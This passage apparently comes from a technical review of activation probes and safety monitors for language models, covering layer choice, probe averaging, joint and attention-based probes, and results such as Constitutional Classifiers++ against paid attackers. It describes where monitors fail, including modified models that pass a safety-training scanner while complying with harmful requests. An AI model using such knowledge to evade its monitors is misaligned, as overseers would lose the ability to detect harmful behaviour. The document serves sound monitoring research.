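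### Steering before the best detection layer

Bajwa and Poesio found that steering does not always work best at the layer where a property is easiest to read. The two matched only for deception, which their probes detected best at layer 12 of 32 and which they steered best at layers 11 to 15. Their probes detected high stakes best at layer 20 and sycophancy best at layer 19, but steering worked best at layers 6 to 10 for both.

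The steering layers were chosen by how far the added direction changed the model's yes-or-no judgement of a transcript, so they may not be the layers that best change the model's own behaviour. A change at an early layer can spread and grow through the many layers that follow. A late layer can represent the property more clearly but leave little computation for a change to influence. A developer who uses a detection sweep to pick a steering layer could therefore end up ten or more layers away from the most effective ones.

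### Models that behave alike but differ inside

Matching behaviour doesn't imply matching activations either. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained two versions each of Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. One version received safety training on 1,000 examples. The other was first trained on 1,000 examples of harmful compliance, then received the same safety training. After training, both versions gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.5% of test requests.

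Yang and colleagues compared the models' activations by mapping each one to the 20 vocabulary tokens most strongly associated with it. A language model then counted the tokens that named a harmful goal or a means of achieving it. The versions with earlier harmful training had higher counts, mostly in the middle and later layers. The gap was close to zero at the first layer and peaked at 0.255 tokens near the middle of the 4-billion-parameter model. In the other two models, it peaked at a later layer.

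The differences are small. The largest gap, averaged over relative depths of 0.45 to 0.90, was 0.106 tokens per list of 20, or about one extra token in every ten lists. With a simpler mapping, the gap at 0.5 billion parameters disappeared. Each model also processed its own answer, so some of the difference could come from how the two versions word their refusals.

The versions did respond differently to more harmful training. After 200 further examples, the 4-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 44.8% of requests with the earlier exposure and 32.9% without it. The gap was smaller in the other two models, and in the 4-billion-parameter model it was gone after 800 examples. Yang and colleagues did not change the activations, so it is unclear whether the extra harmful concepts caused the faster relapse. But testing only the models' answers before this further training would have missed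 that they differed.

### Scanning every layer can still fail

If the reading from one layer is misleading, an obvious remedy is to check more layers. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, tested this on a scanner for models whose safety training has been weakened or removed. The scanner measures how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie along their difference-of-means direction at one selected layer. A model passes if the gap is above 3.5 standard deviations.

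Two of the 14 models passed but complied with nearly every harmful request. They were a modified Gemma 2 9B, with a gap of 4.54, and DarkIdol, a modified Llama-3.1-8B, with a gap of 5.45. Messenger then measured the gap at every layer between 20% and 90% of the models' depth. DarkIdol's gap never fell below 4.01. The modified Gemma's fell to 3.12 at layer 8, but the original Gemma's fell to 3.21 at the same layer, so a rule strict enough to catch the modified Gemma would also have flagged the original.

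Comparing the directions with those of the original model caught the modified Gemma but not DarkIdol. Catching Gemma depended on reading several layers, because the cosine similarity between its directions and the original's was 0.83 at the layer the scanner selects, just above the cutoff of 0.8, and 0.70 at the layer where it was lowest.

This is evidence against the idea that adding more layers will fix a monitor, but it doesn't rule out that a joint probe could work. Messenger measured each layer separately and never fitted a probe across them. The scan also left out the last tenth of the network, where the refusal probe on Qwen3-1.7B did best. More importantly, it tested at every layer whether the model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and both modified models still separated them while answering the harmful ones.

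### Choosing what a monitor should detect

A probe can estimate either whether a request is harmful or whether the model will comply with it, depending on its training labels. If the model refuses every harmful training example and answers every harmless one, both sets of labels divide the examples the same way, and the probe may learn either distinction. Zhao and colleagues separated the two by including harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

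For flagging dangerous requests, recognition is the better target, because the probe can work even when the model fails to refuse. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness clusters at the end of the instruction. On persuasion-based jailbreaks of Qwen2, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. But a high harmfulness score does not mean the model will refuse. In Li and Harris's experiment, 62 prompts scored as harmful and still received a harmful answer.

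To predict compliance, a developer needs labels based on what the model did. Even with those labels, the text-only check that Garg recommends is worth running. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), probes at middle to late layers predicted almost perfectly whether an AI agent would ask a clarifying question or act. But a baseline using only the prompt's content reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99 on Qwen, so the probes' near-perfect scores were little evidence that they had detected the model's decision.

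The most urgent case is a harmful request that the model is about to answer. To detect it, a monitor may need to read harmfulness and compliance from different layers or tokens. A monitor can also read the response, where Chua and colleagues found strong signals for both DAN and PAIR, but by then the model has started writing the harmful answer.

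## Averaging separate layer probes versus fitting one linear probe to all layers

A developer can use linear probes on several layers by fitting one probe per layer and averaging their outputs, or by fitting a single probe to all the layers together. Both take the same compute to run, because each multiplies every activation entry by one weight. The choice therefore depends on which method finds better weights and how much labelled data each needs.

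### When averaging helps

Suppose that each of K probes gives a text a score equal to its class mean plus an error. All the errors have variance σ², and among texts of the same class, any two probes' errors have correlation ρ. The error of the average score then has variance

σ²(1 + (K−1)ρ) / K

The variance of the averaged error is the sum of K variances of σ² and K(K−1) covariances of ρσ², divided by K². It falls to σ²/K if the errors are independent and stays at σ² if they are identical.

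With normally distributed errors, a probe whose class means differ by Δ has an AUROC of Φ(Δ/(σ√2)), where Φ is again the normal distribution function. An AUROC of 0.80 means that Δ/(σ√2) is 0.84. Averaging five such probes leaves Δ unchanged and shrinks σ:

| Correlation between errors | Share of error variance left | AUROC of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 36% | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.86 |
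| 0.9 | 92% | 0.81 |

Averaging more probes does little when they are highly correlated, because the variance of the average cannot fall below ρσ², where ρ is the correlation between probes and σ² is the variance of each one. At a correlation of 0.9, averaging even a thousand probes would leave about 90% of a single probe's variance.

Probes on real layers also differ in how well they perform. The table compares the plain average of two probes' scores with the best possible weighting, for probes with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 and equal error variance.

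| Correlation between errors | Better probe alone | Plain average | Best weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

At a correlation of 0.9, averaging is worse than using the better probe alone. The best weighting subtracts about 0.63 times the weaker probe's score from the better probe's score, which removes more error than signal. The joint probe in the earlier two-layer example worked the same way, but it cancelled the nuisance completely.

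Highly correlated errors therefore hurt averaging but can help a joint fit if the layers contain different amounts of signal. If all the probes are equally good and every pair has the same correlation, the plain average is the best linear combination of their scores. A joint probe might still do better, because it can choose different directions within each layer from the ones the separate probes use, instead of only combining their scores.

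### LayerMix

Lee and colleagues turned score averaging into a procedure called LayerMix, for detecting hallucinated answers. It reads the last token's activation and has three steps:

1. At every layer, fit a logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights, and measure its AUROC by five-fold cross-validation on the training data.
2. Keep the five layers with the highest scores.
3. Refit a probe at each of these layers on all the training data, and average the five predicted probabilities.

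With 5,000 examples, this takes about 35 seconds on one GPU once the activations are available. The table shows the average AUROC over three models and three datasets. CLAP is a small attention network that reads all the layers. "Best single layer" means the layer that turned out best in each case.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.918 |
| CLAP | 0.928 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| Average of all layers | 0.944 |
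| Best single layer | 0.952 |
| LayerMix | 0.954 |

The gain over the best single layer was only 0.002, and it was statistically significant in only six of the nine combinations of model and dataset. Lee and colleagues present the method mainly as a way to avoid needing to know the best layer in advance. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the best layer was 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, 16 in Mistral-7B and 18 in Qwen2.5-7B. On other datasets, it shifted to layers 12 and 13 in Llama and to layer 14 in Mistral, but stayed at 18 in Qwen.

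LayerMix gained 0.013 over always using the middle layer. Lee and colleagues say this would cut false positives by a relative 15% to 20% with the threshold set to catch 90% of hallucinations. Most of this gain probably comes from choosing good layers, not from averaging them. A single layer picked by cross-validation would be the fairest baseline, but the paper doesn't list one separately from the best layer. With thousands of training examples, cross-validation would probably pick a layer close to the best.

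The results match the variance formula fairly well. If all five probes were as good as the best one, a rise from 0.952 to 0.954 would imply an error correlation of about 0.97. If the five probes averaged 0.948, the implied correlation would be about 0.91. These figures assume normal errors, but any plausible version of the calculation gives a high correlation.

Lee and colleagues also tried choosing five layers for their diversity, which should lower the correlation. That scored 0.944, the same as averaging every layer. The more varied layers were presumably weaker, which outweighed the gain in independence. The number of layers hardly mattered, with every choice from three to ten scoring between 0.952 and 0.954.

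Averaging all layers sometimes works just as well, though. On TruthfulQA, it scored 0.916 against 0.942 for LayerMix, but on FaithDial, a set of dialogues about supplied facts, it scored 0.958 against 0.957. The harm from including bad layers evidently depends on how bad they are.

In a larger test with 25 models of up to 70 billion parameters, LayerMix matched or beat the best single layer in 72 of 75 cases. The largest gain was 0.008, in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. In Llama-3.1-70B, LayerMix tied with the best layer on TruthfulQA at 0.979 and beat it by 0.005 and 0.001 on the other two datasets.

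All of these results come from paired examples, in which the dataset supplies a correct and a hallucinated answer and the model only reads them. Lee and colleagues also ran a pilot on 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote itself. On these answers, the difference-of-means direction from the paired examples had an AUROC of 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. Its cosine similarity with the direction fitted to the generated answers was −0.095, so the two were almost perpendicular. Averaging probes from more layers couldn't fix that if every probe were fitted to the same paired data. The pilot doesn't show how LayerMix would perform if it were fitted to generated answers.

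### Neighbouring layers repeat each other

The correlations may be high because most layers change the activation only slightly. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) measured the angle between a token's activations before and after each layer. In Pythia-410m, a small language model, the first and last layers turned the activation by nearly 90 degrees, while the middle layers turned it by similar small amounts for 99.6% of tokens. They represent the typical pattern with an angle of 0.45 radians (26 degrees), which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.90 between neighbouring activations.

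The paper compares three accounts of what the middle layers do. Layers might build increasingly abstract features from earlier ones, follow a smooth path in small steps, or act like an ensemble, where each layer makes a similar correction with a different error and the errors partly cancel. If the first account were right, the representations of simple inputs would stop changing early, but almost none did. If the second were right, neighbouring layers' updates would point in similar directions, but they were only weakly correlated.

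Deeper models also made smaller updates per layer, roughly in inverse proportion to depth. Liu and colleagues used about 200 results from an earlier set of training runs to estimate that the part of a model's loss due to limited depth falls as depth to the power −1.2 ± 0.3. They conclude that most layers behave like an ensemble, but that no single account fits every layer.

This research is about the model's own loss, not probes, but it suggests why averaging probes helps so little. A late activation contains the sum of the earlier updates, so if the layers act as an ensemble, the model has already done the averaging before a probe is applied.

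Suppose five consecutive layers each add the same amount of signal along one direction, plus independent noise of the same size. If a probe on the fifth layer has an AUROC of 0.80, the average of the five layers' probes has an AUROC of about 0.78. The average does worse because it includes the first layer's update five times and the fifth's only once, while the fifth layer's activation includes each update once. Equal weights are optimal here, so a joint probe couldn't beat the fifth layer's probe either.

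In the same toy model, the errors at an earlier layer j and a later layer k have a correlation of √(j/k). For layers 16 to 20, which Lee and colleagues give as a typical LayerMix selection for Qwen2.5-7B, the average pairwise correlation would be 0.95, within the range of 0.91 to 0.97 implied by their AUROCs. The agreement may be partly luck, since real layers add different amounts of signal and some erase it.

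Layers farther apart overlap less. Layers 5 and 20 have a correlation of 0.5 in the toy model, but layer 5 is a much weaker detector. One compromise is to spread the layers out and drop the weak ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues do this in their averaging detector, which leaves out any layer whose probe has a training loss of 0.6 or more (random guessing gives 0.69).

### Gains that averaging alone cannot explain

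Nordby, Pais and Parrack (2026) report much larger gains in *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling*. They found that combining probes from several layers to detect deception improved AUROC by 29% on Insider Trading and by 78% on Harm-Pressure Knowledge, two tests from Liars' Bench, a collection of deception datasets. The abstract doesn't specify which single-layer probe is the baseline, or whether the gains are relative or in percentage points.

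The method's listed AUROCs are 0.953 on Insider Trading and 0.910 on Harm-Pressure Knowledge. If the gains are relative, the single-layer baselines scored about 0.74 and 0.51. If the gains are in percentage points, the second baseline scored 0.13, which would make it a strong detector with its sign reversed. Relative gains are more plausible, and they fit the paper's statement that single-layer probes fail entirely on some types of deception.

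Averaging equally poor probes couldn't raise AUROC from 0.51 to 0.91. By the formula above, that would take more than 2,000 probes with independent errors, and no language model has that many layers. Even the rise from 0.74 to 0.953 would take about seven such probes, but the errors of probes on neighbouring layers are far from independent. So either some layers must have been much better than the baseline, or the ensemble must have used weights that exploit differences between layers.

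If some layers were much better than others, the gain would come mostly from avoiding a bad choice of layer. Nordby and colleagues report that the best layer varies across models and tasks. LayerMix also avoids that choice, but a bad choice did much less harm in Lee and colleagues' data, where a randomly chosen layer still averaged 0.918. If the gain came from the fitted weights instead, it would be better evidence for a global objective. A comparison with the best single layer for each test would help distinguish the two explanations.

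Nordby and colleagues also found that deception directions rotate gradually from layer to layer. They argue that this explains why single-layer probes are fragile and why ensembles work. Rotation does explain why weights fitted at layer 10 may fail at layer 20, but not why a new probe fitted at layer 20 would fail, or why combining probes fitted at both layers would help.

To see this, suppose a model simply rotates the whole activation between two layers, so h(2) = R·h(1) for some rotation R. The best direction rotates with it, so w(2) = R·w(1), and the two probes give every text the same score:

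w(2)·h(2) = w(1)·h(1)

The probes' errors then have a correlation of 1, and averaging doesn't help, no matter how large the rotation is. Averaging helps only if the noise along the new direction differs from the noise along the old one. That could happen in a real model, where new updates add signal and noise in dimensions that earlier layers barely used. Measuring the correlation between the probes' errors would test this more directly than measuring the angle between their directions.

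### One linear probe on every layer

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic use a joint linear probe in the safety system they call Constitutional Classifiers++. It flags exchanges in which the model gives dangerous help, in this case with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At each token t, they join the activations from all layers into one long vector ψ(t) and compute a single score, or logit:

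z(t) = W·ψ(t) + b

The monitor has to work while the model is writing, so it needs a score at every token. A single odd token could trigger a false alarm, so during training they average the logits over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄(t) = (1/16) [ z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15) ]

In use, they replace this with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked less well.

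The training labels create another difficulty, because each label describes a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with the same harmless words as an innocent one. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to be uncertain about those words instead of treating them as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's cross-entropy by how strongly the probe suspects harm there:

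loss = Σ v(t)·ℓ(σ(z̄(t)), y), with v(t) = exp(z̄(t)) / Σₛ exp(z̄(s))

For example, suppose the smoothed logits at three tokens are −2, −1 and 3. The weights are then 0.007, 0.018 and 0.976. If the exchange is harmful, the unweighted average of the three losses is 1.16, mostly because of the first two tokens. The weighted loss is 0.08, because treating the opening as harmless adds very little to it. If the exchange is innocent, the unweighted average is again 1.16, but the weighted loss is 2.98, almost all of it from the one confident false alarm. This weighting suits a monitor that can stop a response as soon as any token crosses the threshold.

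To test the design, they trained probes on Claude Sonnet 4 and ran them on about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to attack the model. They set each threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe that read all layers, and more succeeded with every smaller set of layers they tried. None of the attackers in this test had contributed to the training data, so the advantage of reading more layers held under at least some distribution shift.

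However, they compared the all-layer probe only with joint probes on fewer layers, not with an average of separate single-layer probes. The result is good evidence for reading many layers, but it doesn't show that the layers need to be fitted jointly. Averaging might have produced much of the same improvement, particularly if different layers respond to different attacks.

They did use averaging elsewhere in the system, to combine the probe with a separate language model trained as a classifier. The probe and the classifier ranked the attacks less similarly than two separate classifiers did. Combining the probe with a classifier cut attack success more than combining the two classifiers did, and equal weights were close to optimal. This is what the variance formula predicts for detectors with different errors. Reading a model's activations and reading its text evidently produce more independent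 errors than reading two neighbouring layers.

The production version guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe runs on every exchange, and during a month of real traffic it passed about 5.5% of them to the separate classifier. For those exchanges, the system adds 0.55 times the probe's logit to 0.45 times the classifier's. The system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. About 198,000 attack attempts exposed one serious weakness.

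The estimate of 377,000 operations per token for an all-layer probe comes from 2 × 46 layers × 4,096 entries. But the estimate is for Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, so the figure should be about 508,000 at the same width. This is still negligible compared with the compute needed for a separate classifier.

Training one probe on all layers is harder because of the volume of activations. At two bytes per number, 46 layers of 4,096 entries take up 377 kilobytes per token, so a 20,000-token exchange takes up 7.5 gigabytes, compared with 0.16 gigabytes for one layer. Cunningham and colleagues found that moving saved activations took longer than recomputing them, so they recomputed them during training and fitted several versions of the probe at once. Fitting a separate probe to every layer would require the same activations, but a developer could process them one layer at a time.

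### How different the two fits are

The two methods differ less than they might seem to, depending on the penalty on large weights. Suppose the training loss is the mean cross-entropy plus (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights. At the minimum, the weights for layer l satisfy

w(l) = (1/(λN)) Σ (y − p)·h(l)

where the sum runs over the N training examples. As explained earlier, the prediction p comes from layer l alone with separate probes and from all the layers in a joint probe.

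If λ is very large, all the weights are small and every p stays close to ½. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, both methods then give

w(l) = (μ₊(l) − μ₋(l)) / (4λ)

This is the difference of the class means at each layer, scaled down. The joint probe is then a sum of separate difference-of-means probes, so it ranks texts almost exactly as their average would. It can also no longer cancel noise shared across layers. In the earlier erasure example, the later layer holds only noise and its class means don't differ, so it would get a weight of zero.

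With a smaller λ, the predictions move away from ½, the layers' weights start to adjust to one another, and the joint probe can learn to subtract. A global objective therefore makes a difference only if the penalty is weak enough. A weaker penalty also lets the probe fit chance patterns in the training data more easily, so it requires more data.

Lee and colleagues did test a joint linear probe alongside LayerMix. They joined the layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each model and fitted one logistic regression. It scored 0.870, far below the same three layers read separately:

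| Layers read | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One quarter of the way | 0.910 |
| Halfway | 0.941 |
| Three quarters of the way | 0.934 |
| All three in a joint probe | 0.870 |

A joint probe can match the halfway probe exactly by giving the other two layers zero weight, so the poor score must come from how the joint probe was fitted. Lee and colleagues used the same penalty setting as for one layer, which restrains the joint probe less because joining three standardised layers roughly triples the total size of the input. This effect still seems too small to explain the poor score, since even one-layer probes with no penalty averaged 0.928.

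They describe this probe as one of 12 tests of specific ideas about how the signal is arranged, not as a tuned competitor. The result therefore shows that a careless joint fit can seriously hurt performance, but it is weak evidence that joint probes are worse in general. A fair comparison would give both methods the same layers and tokens, tune the penalty separately for each, and test them on both familiar and new kinds of data.

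### How many labels a joint probe needs

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) measured how quickly an all-layer probe improves with more labels. They built six datasets of up to a million examples each, on topics including false statements, sycophancy and harmful requests. The examples come in nearly identical pairs, such as a true statement and the same statement with a wrong answer, so that a probe can't score well on topic or style alone.

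Wu and Wei compared the Constitutional Classifiers++ design, which fits one linear probe to all layers, with a logistic regression on the last token at one layer. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the all-layer probe has 100,352 weights and the one-layer probe has 3,584. For judging true and false statements in Qwen2.5-32B, the one-layer probe was better with fewer than about 9,100 labels, and the all-layer probe was better with more. Based on smaller models, Wu and Wei had predicted that this crossover would occur at 9,300 labels. They also predicted that with a million labels, the AUROC would be 0.923 for the one-layer probe and 0.935 for the all-layer probe, a difference of only 0.012.

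They fitted a formula to the all-layer probe's error, defined as 1 − AUROC. For a model with N billion parameters and D labels, the error is

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

For Qwen2.5 on this task, E(N), the error that remains with unlimited labels, is 0.15·N^(−0.22), and B is 3,400. The predicted AUROC for the 32-billion-parameter model is about 0.77 with 1,000 labels, 0.91 with 10,000 and 0.93 with a million. The formula's predictions are typically off by about 0.03, so they are more useful for planning than for choosing between options with similar AUROCs.

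The crossing point will differ for other models and tasks. B ranged from 400 for the Qwen3.5 models to 3,400 for Qwen2.5, so some families need far fewer labels than others. In 200 randomly drawn comparisons, always choosing the all-layer probe picked the better probe, or one within 0.005 of it, 61% of the time. Switching from the one-layer to the all-layer probe at 10,000 labels raised this to 68%, and using the fitted formulas raised it to 82%.

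These results don't isolate the effect of reading more layers, because the all-layer probe also scores every token and takes the highest smoothed score. The extra tokens could account for some of its advantage and some of its need for labels. The crossing still fits the expectation that a probe with many more weights needs more data. Lee and colleagues' datasets had between 4,135 and 20,000 examples, so a shortage of labels may also have held back their joint probe.

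A shortage of labels should affect averaging less than fitting one probe to all layers, because each averaged probe has only one layer's weights to fit. Even one layer can have too many weights to fit well with a few hundred labels. Lee and colleagues found that with 200 or fewer examples, logistic regression on a whole activation did worse than a method that first compressed the activation to three numbers. Logistic regression did better from 500 examples upwards.

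### Reading one layer and spending the effort on tokens

Google's Gemini probes read only one layer, from the middle of the model. Kramár and colleagues worked instead on how to combine information across tokens. Their selected probe passes each activation through a small neural network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and keeps the highest average. A probe that averaged over all tokens missed short attacks in very long prompts because the other tokens diluted the signal, and keeping the highest window average avoids this.

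Two simpler linear probes, also on one layer, serve as baselines. One averages the score over all tokens, and the other takes the highest value of a moving average in which each new token counts for half. The weighted error in the table combines results on nine test sets and counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

| How the probe combines tokens | Missed short attacks | Missed attacks in very long prompts | False alarms on very long harmless prompts | Weighted error |
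|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Highest window, with small network | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |

Changing how the probe combines tokens cut the share of attacks missed in long prompts from 99% to 3%. Averaging scores from more layers would have helped little, because long prompts would have diluted every layer's score in the same way. Long prompts also make extra layers expensive to train on. Even with one layer, including long prompts in the training data raised training costs 22-fold, because the activations for up to a million tokens didn't fit in the accelerators' memory.

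The moving-average probe comes from Anthropic's 2025 work on monitors that use little compute, by Hoagy Cunningham, Alwin Peng and others. That work focused mainly on a third option, building a classifier from the model's last few layers. In the smallest version, the developer retrains only a copy of the final layer and reuses the earlier layers' computation. The original final layer still generates the response.

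A retrained final layer takes much more computation to run than a linear probe. Each of the 62 layers in a 27-billion-parameter model has roughly 0.4 billion parameters, so running a retrained copy alongside the original takes nearly 0.9 billion extra operations per token. That is well over a thousand times as many as an all-layer linear probe, but about a ninth as many as a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

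The retrained layer can do things that no linear probe can. Its attention can gather information from other tokens, and its feed-forward network can multiply features together. A joint linear probe benefits from such computations only when the model has already done them, as in the erasure example. The retrained layer takes its input from a single depth, but it can compute the product itself if that input still contains the features and the labels are sufficient for it to learn how.

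## Readers that learn which layers to attend to

A joint linear probe applies the same weights to every text. If invented dates are easiest to read at one depth and faulty reasoning at another, fixed weights have to be a compromise. A probe with attention can weight the layers differently for each text, based on the activations.

### How attention across layers works

Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, built a probe of this kind called CLAP. It takes the activation h(l) from every layer at the last token of an answer, then works in four steps:

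1. Multiply each activation by a learned matrix, shared by all layers, that shrinks it to 128 numbers.
2. Line up the shrunken activations in order of depth, like words in a sentence, and put one extra learned vector at the front.
3. Run this sequence through a small transformer with one or two layers.
4. Apply a linear classifier to the output at the extra vector's position.

The attention happens in step 3. The extra vector produces a query q, and each layer's item produces a key k(l) and a value v(l). With m the length of each key, the weights and the summary are

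weight of layer l = exp(q·k(l)/√m) / Σⱼ exp(q·k(j)/√m)

summary = Σ (weight of layer l)·v(l)

Miftakhova and Zaytsev's hallucination probe weights tokens in much the same way. The query starts out the same for every text, but the keys come from the activations, so the weights differ between texts.

Suppose that in half of all texts, layer 10 holds the label s (+1 or −1) and layer 20 holds only noise with a standard deviation of 3. In the other half, the layers swap roles. A joint linear probe has to use the same pair of weights for both halves, and by symmetry it learns equal ones. Its output is always s plus noise, which gives an AUROC of about 0.68. If the activations also show which half a text belongs to, an attention probe can give the informative layer a score of 2 and the other layer a score of −2. The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.98 and 0.02, which removes almost all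 the noise and brings the AUROC close to 1.

A reader can learn which layer to use for each example only if the example contains a readable cue. A probe with a hidden layer could also learn to choose a layer from this cue, though attention makes that rule easier to express. On new kinds of text, the cue may point to the wrong layer.

### How much CLAP gained

Suresh and colleagues tested CLAP on five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using two sets of factual questions and one set of reasoning questions. For each question, they collected the model's most likely answer and 8 or 10 randomly sampled ones. The sampled answers to one question can include both right and wrong ones, so a probe can't tell them apart just by recognising hard questions. The table shows AUROC on the sampled answers, averaged over the five models.

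| Probe | Trained on most likely answers | Trained on sampled answers too |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last layer | 0.770 | 0.830 |
| Nonlinear, last layer | 0.774 | 0.835 |
| CLAP, all layers | 0.779 | 0.845 |

More varied training data raised every probe's score by at least 0.06. With the same training data, CLAP beat the last-layer probes by 0.005 to 0.016. The last layer is also a weak baseline, since a probe on the middle layer beat CLAP in Lee and colleagues' comparison.

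A second experiment used stronger baselines. Suresh and colleagues fitted a separate linear probe to each layer and tested it on a different dataset from the one it was trained on, for 20 pairs of datasets. They combined the probes in four ways. Averaged over the five models, CLAP's relative gain in AUROC was:

- 3.9% over the last layer's probe
- 3.6% over a majority vote of all the probes
- 1.4% over the probe that did best on validation data from the training domain
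- 0.7% over the most confident probe, chosen separately for each text

The most-confident rule is a crude way to choose a layer for each text and needs no joint training, yet it did better than CLAP on two of the five models. Choosing layers text by text may therefore be useful, but a global objective seems to add little to it here.

Suresh and colleagues also compared CLAP with a probe that shrinks each layer's activation, joins the results and applies a linear classifier. This is still a joint linear probe because it has no nonlinear step before the classifier. Both probes read every layer at one token and have about a million weights, so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of attention. The results are for Llama-7B, and the last two columns show transfer to questions about which country a city is in.

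| Probe | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA to cities | Natural Questions to cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint linear | 0.826 | 0.869 | 0.568 | 0.544 |
| CLAP | 0.820 | 0.866 | 0.574 | 0.558 |

On familiar data, the joint linear probe did slightly better than CLAP. Suresh and colleagues cite the transfer results as evidence for attention, but CLAP leads there by 0.006 and 0.014, while the standard deviations across three training runs range from 0.010 to 0.026. Neither probe does much better than guessing on the city questions.

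CLAP was still useful as a detector. Across three models and two datasets, 42.1% of the models' default answers were free of hallucination. Replacing the answers CLAP flagged with ones from a different decoding method raised the share to 53.8%. If the model also declined to answer whenever CLAP flagged the replacement, 65.7% of the answers it gave were free of hallucination, and it declined 27.0% of the time. Declining after the first flag instead gave a similar 67.6%, but the model declined 51.5% of the time.

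### Attending over tokens and layers

The probe in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) reads every token at every layer, whereas CLAP reads only one token. It first combines the tokens within each layer into one summary vector, then combines the layer summaries into a single vector, which it passes to a linear classifier.

They tried three ways of combining vectors, each time using the same one for both stages. Direct pooling takes the mean or the maximum of each entry and has no learned parameters. A scoring gate learns a vector w and gives each input x(i) a score of tanh(w·x(i)). It turns the scores into weights with the same exponential formula as CLAP, then takes a weighted average of the inputs.

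The third method, multi-head self-attention, updates each input with information from all the others, using several sets of weights, then pools the results. The main test was ToxicChat, a set of 10,166 real user prompts labelled for toxicity. The scores are F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged prompts that are toxic) and recall (the share of toxic prompts that the probe flags), multiplied by 100.

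| Method | Added weights | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct pooling | about 3,000 | 73.5 | 77.4 | 73.2 |
| Scoring gate | about 100,000 | 80.5 | 79.2 | 80.9 |
| Multi-head attention | 26 to 35 million | 84.5 | 86.2 | 83.8 |

A separate 780-million-parameter classifier trained for this task scored 82.2, so the attention probe beat it on all three models.

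These gains come from how the probe combines what it reads, since direct pooling also reads every layer. The experiment changes the token stage and the layer stage together, so a probe with attention over tokens at one well-chosen layer might score about as well. The number of weights also differs by a factor of 10,000 between the first and last rows, although size alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. When Meyoyan and Del Corro varied the attention probe on Llama from 18 million to 283 million weights, F1 stayed between 82.8 and 84.5 with no steady trend.

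The gap was wider under distribution shift. Trained and tested on WildGuardMix, a larger safety dataset, direct pooling scored 82.8 and multi-head attention scored 88.6. On ToxicChat prompts, the same probes scored 53.3 and 72.9, while WildGuard, a separate 7-billion-parameter safety model, scored 70.8. Learned weighting helped more on new data than on familiar data, which is evidence against overfitting as the explanation for its gains.

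Meyoyan and Del Corro also plotted the scoring gate's weights for each layer of Llama-3.2-3B. For toxic prompts, the gate spread its weight over layers 17 to 28. For harmless prompts, it put most of the weight on the last two layers and a little on the input embeddings. Misclassified prompts had the pattern of the class the probe wrongly chose. Meyoyan and Del Corro conclude that the safety signal is spread across depth and that reading only one layer can discard evidence.

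The weights are weak evidence for that, partly because of the formula. Since tanh never exceeds 1 or falls below −1, no input can get more than e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of another. With 28 layers and the embeddings, the largest weight that one layer can get is

e / (e + 28/e) ≈ 0.21

The gate would have to put at least 79% of its weight on other layers even if one layer held all of the signal. Neighbouring layers also contain much of the same information, so a probe can spread its weight over them without gaining anything.

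The same limit applies to tokens, whereas ordinary attention scores have no such limit. In a 500-token prompt, one token can get at most 1.5% of the weight. A ten-token attack in a 100,000-token prompt would get less than 0.1%, so the gate would probably dilute short attacks much as Google's averaging probe did.

The probes add much less latency than separate safety models. Processing a prompt and generating one token took 26 milliseconds with Llama alone, 31 with the scoring gate and 40 with multi-head attention. Running a separate classifier first raised the total to between 88 and 123 milliseconds.

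### Flat and hierarchical transformers

A probe with attention over both tokens and layers can be flat or hierarchical. A flat probe treats every activation as an item in one long sequence, so any token at any layer can attend to any other. A hierarchical probe first summarizes each layer by attending across its tokens, then attends across the layer summaries. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares these two designs and three others.

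Llama-2-7B answered questions about short passages, some of which did not contain the answer. A second language model labeled each answer by whether the passage supported it. The researchers kept activations from all 32 layers for up to 96 tokens, and used 10,500 answers for training and 5,000 for testing.

| Probe | Cross-validation AUROC | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all layers and tokens, then a small network | 0.756 | 0.744 |
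| Average of tokens, then a small network at each layer, outputs summed | 0.800 | 0.807 |
| Attention across layers at each token, then across tokens | 0.828 | 0.829 |
| Flat transformer | 0.852 | 0.849 |
| Hierarchical transformer | 0.849 | 0.858 |

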